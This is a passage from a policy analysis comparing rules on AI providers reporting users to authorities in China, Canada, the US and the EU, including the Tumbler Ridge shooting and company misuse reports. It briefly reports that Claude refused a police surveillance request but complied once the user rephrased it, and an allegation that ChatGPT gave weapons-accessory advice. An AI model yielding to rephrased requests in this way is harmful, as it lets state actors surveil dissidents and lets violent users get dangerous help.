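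The authorities receive information mainly about the service as a whole. A provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace administration before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment must explain how the provider identifies users in extreme situations and responds to emergencies. If the service poses a major safety risk, the provider must take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep the relevant records. Latham & Watkins lists no duty to report an individual user to the authorities.

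Companion services that use generative AI must still comply with the Interim Measures, so a provider that discovers a user running a scam through a companion must report the scam under Article 14. Being suicidal is not illegal, so in that case the provider contacts a relative or friend instead. It is less clear what a provider must do when a user confides a plan to hurt someone else, because the duty to call an emergency contact mainly concerns danger to the user, and describing a plan may not amount to using the service for illegal activities. The provider would probably report the user anyway, since reporting carries little risk for it.

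The companion rules also bar providers from giving conversation records to third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user explicitly agrees. A report required by Article 14 would fall under the first exception. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life and health and causes harm.

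### Evidence from practice

The best recent enforcement figures come from a national CAC campaign against AI misuse. According to *China cracks down on AI misuse*, a 2 September 2026 report from the state news agency Xinhua, cyberspace authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of unlawful or rule-violating content, acted against more than 49,000 accounts, and dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps. The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people, and content that harms minors.

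These totals do not separate out the cases that began with a provider's report. Officials may have found the material themselves, the public may have complained, or platforms may have removed it on official orders. The totals also combine illegal content with content that only breaks rules, and Xinhua does not say when the count began. Many of the items may have come from social networks, where people post AI-generated content, rather than from the companies whose models produced it. The published examples include accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to impersonate public figures, and platforms hosting AI characters with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue.

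According to Xinhua, regulators in Beijing directed platforms during the campaign to improve their detection of new variants of banned material, and regulators in Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves. The companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot tightened their review of training data and output. Xinhua does not mention any company informing the authorities about a user. Companies may still send such reports, since a news item about a campaign would have little reason to describe routine correspondence with regulators.

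The totals raise a question about how literally anyone applies the duty. Authorities removed more than a hundred items for every account they acted against. If companies had found even a small share of the 5.61 million items themselves and reported each one separately, regulators would have received tens of thousands of reports. It seems more likely that companies report in batches, report only serious cases, or often do not report at all, though the figures don't show which.

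Better evidence would be a count of Article 14 reports, a penalty for failing to send one, or a prosecution that began with one. Xinhua gives none of these, and neither do the guides by Inside Privacy and Latham & Watkins. Lawyers would have reason to mention a penalty that their clients might face, but its absence from the guides is weak evidence that none has been imposed, since both are short and deal mainly with new rules. Such cases are most likely to appear in local penalty notices and court judgments in Chinese, though a judgment might say only that the police had "received a lead", without naming the company that supplied it.

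## The debate in Canada, the United States and Europe

Article 14 requires reports to the authorities but not to the public. Debate outside China often treats these two kinds of reporting as one, although a company can do either without the other. OpenAI and Anthropic publish accounts of how people misuse their models, though no law requires them to. They also have no general duty in Canada or the United States to call the police about a user who seems dangerous.

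### What the companies publish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published on 25 February, contains seven case studies. Two concern scams that very likely originated in Cambodia, one concerns suspicious emails from China to American officials and analysts, and four concern covert influence operations. OpenAI describes who seems to have been behind the accounts, what they did and how much effect they had. It rates the reach of influence operations on a six-step scale. Its figures for the scams come largely from what the scammers typed. In one case, their messages suggested that they were pursuing hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

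The report appeared 15 days after a ChatGPT user killed eight people in Canada, but none of its seven cases is about a lone user who might be planning violence. OpenAI's later reports also deal with organised campaigns. In October it described a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America and a group of invented Iranian journalists (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

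Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, cyberattacks and biological misuse. Anthropic writes that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is. The company also says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", a phrase that doesn't specify which authorities received which users' details.

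A separate analysis by Anthropic comes closer to a count, drawing on 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. But it covers only one kind of misuse, and banning an account is not the same as referring a user to police.

### When the suspect works for the state

Public misuse reports are most useful when the suspected user works for a government, because a confidential report to that government might never be published. Both companies have documented such cases in China.

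OpenAI banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI found matching hashtags and memes online, though hardly anyone had viewed them. Other status reports described a much larger effort against dissidents, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to one, operators had spread a fake obituary of a living dissident, and OpenAI found press coverage of such a hoax from 2023.

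Anthropic's case involves three operations it links to Chinese municipal police and state security bodies. One user, apparently in a city's cyber police unit, used Claude to monitor public sentiment and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. Another obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which covered coercive questioning and close monitoring. A state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

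If these users had chosen a Chinese chatbot, the provider might not have considered the activity illegal, and any report under Article 14 would have gone to Chinese authorities, possibly including the police force the users worked for. Publication gave dissidents and foreign governments a warning that a confidential report would not have given them. It also exposed weaknesses in the company's product. Anthropic admits that Claude refused one of the surveillance requests but complied when the user rephrased it, and that in another operation it complied over many sessions.

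Voluntary publication is limited because the company chooses which cases to publish and could stop publishing altogether. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes accounts, likely from China, that spread claims about AI data centres raising household electricity bills. OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in that debate. The finding may well be right, but readers cannot know which other cases the company left out.

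### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed what to do, and some wanted to alert the Canadian police. At the time the company referred users to the police only if it saw a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Managers judged that the conversations did not meet this standard, and OpenAI banned the account without contacting the police.

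On 10 February 2026 the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia (toll from Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force that also polices most of the province. It later disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban.

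Within weeks OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had lowered its reporting threshold. Users no longer have to mention a target, a means and a time before the company considers referring them to the police, and OpenAI said it would have referred the 2025 account under the new criteria. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. But the new threshold is OpenAI's own policy, and other companies can set theirs higher.

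British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). This is possible but hard to prove. The police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A warning from OpenAI might have made them look again, or they might have filed it without acting.

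OpenAI and officials in British Columbia also disagree about what the company must disclose. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said that OpenAI had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The provincial privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents for an investigation, and OpenAI asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In November a media report alleged that ChatGPT had advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapons accessories (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). If so, an earlier call to the police would have dealt with only part of the problem, because the model's output is also at issue.

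### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's federal government introduced a digital safety bill on 10 June 2026. It would set up a Digital Safety Commission to regulate large social media services and chatbots, and smaller ones the government designates as risky. The bill covers chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user, which probably includes general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as companion apps.

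As worded, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) does not require companies to report dangerous users to the police. Instead, section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, what information to include and how to send it. The guidelines must cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's old one, because the danger need not be imminent.

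The Act does not require operators to search their services proactively for harmful content, although section 12 allows regulations that make them use technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. On its own, section 12 would let a company avoid awkward decisions about police referrals by not looking. Section 51 makes that harder for chatbot companies, because if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by human beings. The chatbot therefore has to recognise such statements, though the company could presumably design it to respond without alerting any employee.

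The bill is stricter about publication. Under section 58, a chatbot operator must submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide on police referrals. It must also give the number of referrals, the name of each police force that received them, and the circumstances. The public version must omit the circumstances and anything else about a referral that could prejudice an investigation, and neither version may contain personal information. An operator could therefore report that it has no criteria and made no referrals, but it would have to publish this.

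Users would have little say over a referral to police. The bill forbids social media companies from mentioning a police report when they tell a user what they did about flagged content. It neither forbids chatbot operators from telling users about a report nor requires them to do so. Social media companies, but not chatbot operators, would also have to keep violent or terrorist content for a year after removing it.

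As of 5 December 2026, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee, according to the Canadian media policy blog post *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026). The committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. Much of the argument in committee has been about age limits for social media and the definition of hate speech, so the section on police referrals may well survive unchanged.

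### Should the law compel police referrals?

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants the law to set a threshold at which AI companies must report a user. The argument for this is that a company has commercial reasons to avoid both bad publicity and a reputation for informing on its customers, and it shouldn't be the only judge of when someone's life is at risk. A legal threshold would also bind companies that lack an adequate safety team. Sharma, the province's attorney general, has gone further and asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026)).

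Canadian law professors Robert Diab and Michael Geist have raised objections about missing context, over-reporting and privacy. A chat log rarely shows whether the user is planning an attack, writing a crime novel or venting. If the law punished only missed reports, as it does in China, companies would report doubtful cases too. Police would then hold records of private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, and some people in distress would stop confiding in a chatbot that might have directed them to help.

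A hypothetical example shows how serious over-reporting could be. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning to kill someone. A filter that catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users would flag 90 planners and about 100,000 innocent people. If employees then reviewed the flags and correctly dismissed 99% of the innocent users, about 1,000 would remain, or about 11 for every planner. The police might still consider that worthwhile, since they already follow up many tips that lead nowhere. But the result depends heavily on the human review, which a company worried about fines might cut short.

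Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, favours a narrow duty, which would avoid the main fault of Article 14, its breadth. A duty limited to imminent danger would spare most innocent users, but it might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI banned almost eight months before the killings. Dropping the imminence requirement would bring in that account, but also many angry teenagers. A threshold of serious violence, imminent or not, as in section 17, seems the better choice if trained people review each case first.

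Another proposal is to send reports to an independent body, which would pass only the serious ones to the police. The United States has a partial precedent. Online services there must report child sexual abuse material they discover to a non-profit clearing house, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It received more than 20 million reports in 2024, so an intermediary does not by itself keep the number of reports manageable. Abusive images are also easier to identify than a user's intentions. A new body would delay urgent cases and hold a large store of sensitive conversations. However, it could build up experience that small companies lack, and it would keep most mistaken reports out of police files. Bill C-34 does not give the Commission this role.

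Publishing detailed case studies can warn offenders that they are being watched or teach others their methods, and even an anonymous description may identify a user in a small town. Yearly totals of flagged accounts, human reviews and police referrals would largely avoid these risks and show how many reports a new law had produced. If the police also published how many of those reports led to action, the public could judge whether the threshold for reporting was too low. Compulsory referral without such figures would bring Canada closer to China's system, though for a much narrower range of offences.

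### American and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours.

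A user's crime could fall under the last category only if it were on a very large scale. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon. The Tumbler Ridge killings would not have qualified. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Both laws require large developers to publish their safety frameworks. California exempts the incident reports from public records requests and will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027.

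American federal law mostly lets companies decide whether to report users' threats of violence. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, a provider may give the authorities a user's communications but is not required to.

Under Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. If the service can't tell which country is concerned, it must inform the authorities of the country where it is established or has its legal representative, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor users. The reporting duty is close to the narrow one that Canadians are debating, and it has applied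 to all hosting services since February 2024.

It is less certain that Article 18 covers chatbots. The article applies to hosting services, which store information provided by users at their request. A chatbot seems to fit this description because it stores users' prompts and conversation histories, but it also writes the answers, and the drafters had websites and social networks in mind. The Act requires all but the smallest services to publish yearly reports on content moderation, but does not expressly require these to include the number of Article 18 notifications. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which is closer to the Californian approach.

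The table compares the main rules. The EU column covers only the Digital Services Act.

| | China: Interim Measures | Canada: Bill C-34 (not yet law) | California and New York | EU: Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Provider discovers illegal content or illegal use | Content suggests that someone may kill or seriously injure another person | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | Hosting service learns of a suspected crime that threatens life or safety |
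| Threshold | None stated | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk | Set by the definition of an incident | Suspicion that the crime has happened, is happening or is likely |
| Recipient | "Relevant competent departments" | RCMP, as a recommendation | State authorities | Police or judicial authorities, or Europol in some cases |
| Deadline | None stated | None in the bill | California: 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger; New York: 72 hours | "Promptly" |
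| Publication | None required | Criteria, number of referrals and police forces notified | Safety frameworks; in California, also an anonymised yearly summary of incidents | Yearly moderation reports, with no express count of these notifications |
| Protection for users | Ban on illegally sharing inputs; no notice of a report | No personal information in plans; guidelines must take account of privacy and free expression; no notice of a referral required | No specific rule on reporting users | No general monitoring; data protection law applies; no notice of a report required |
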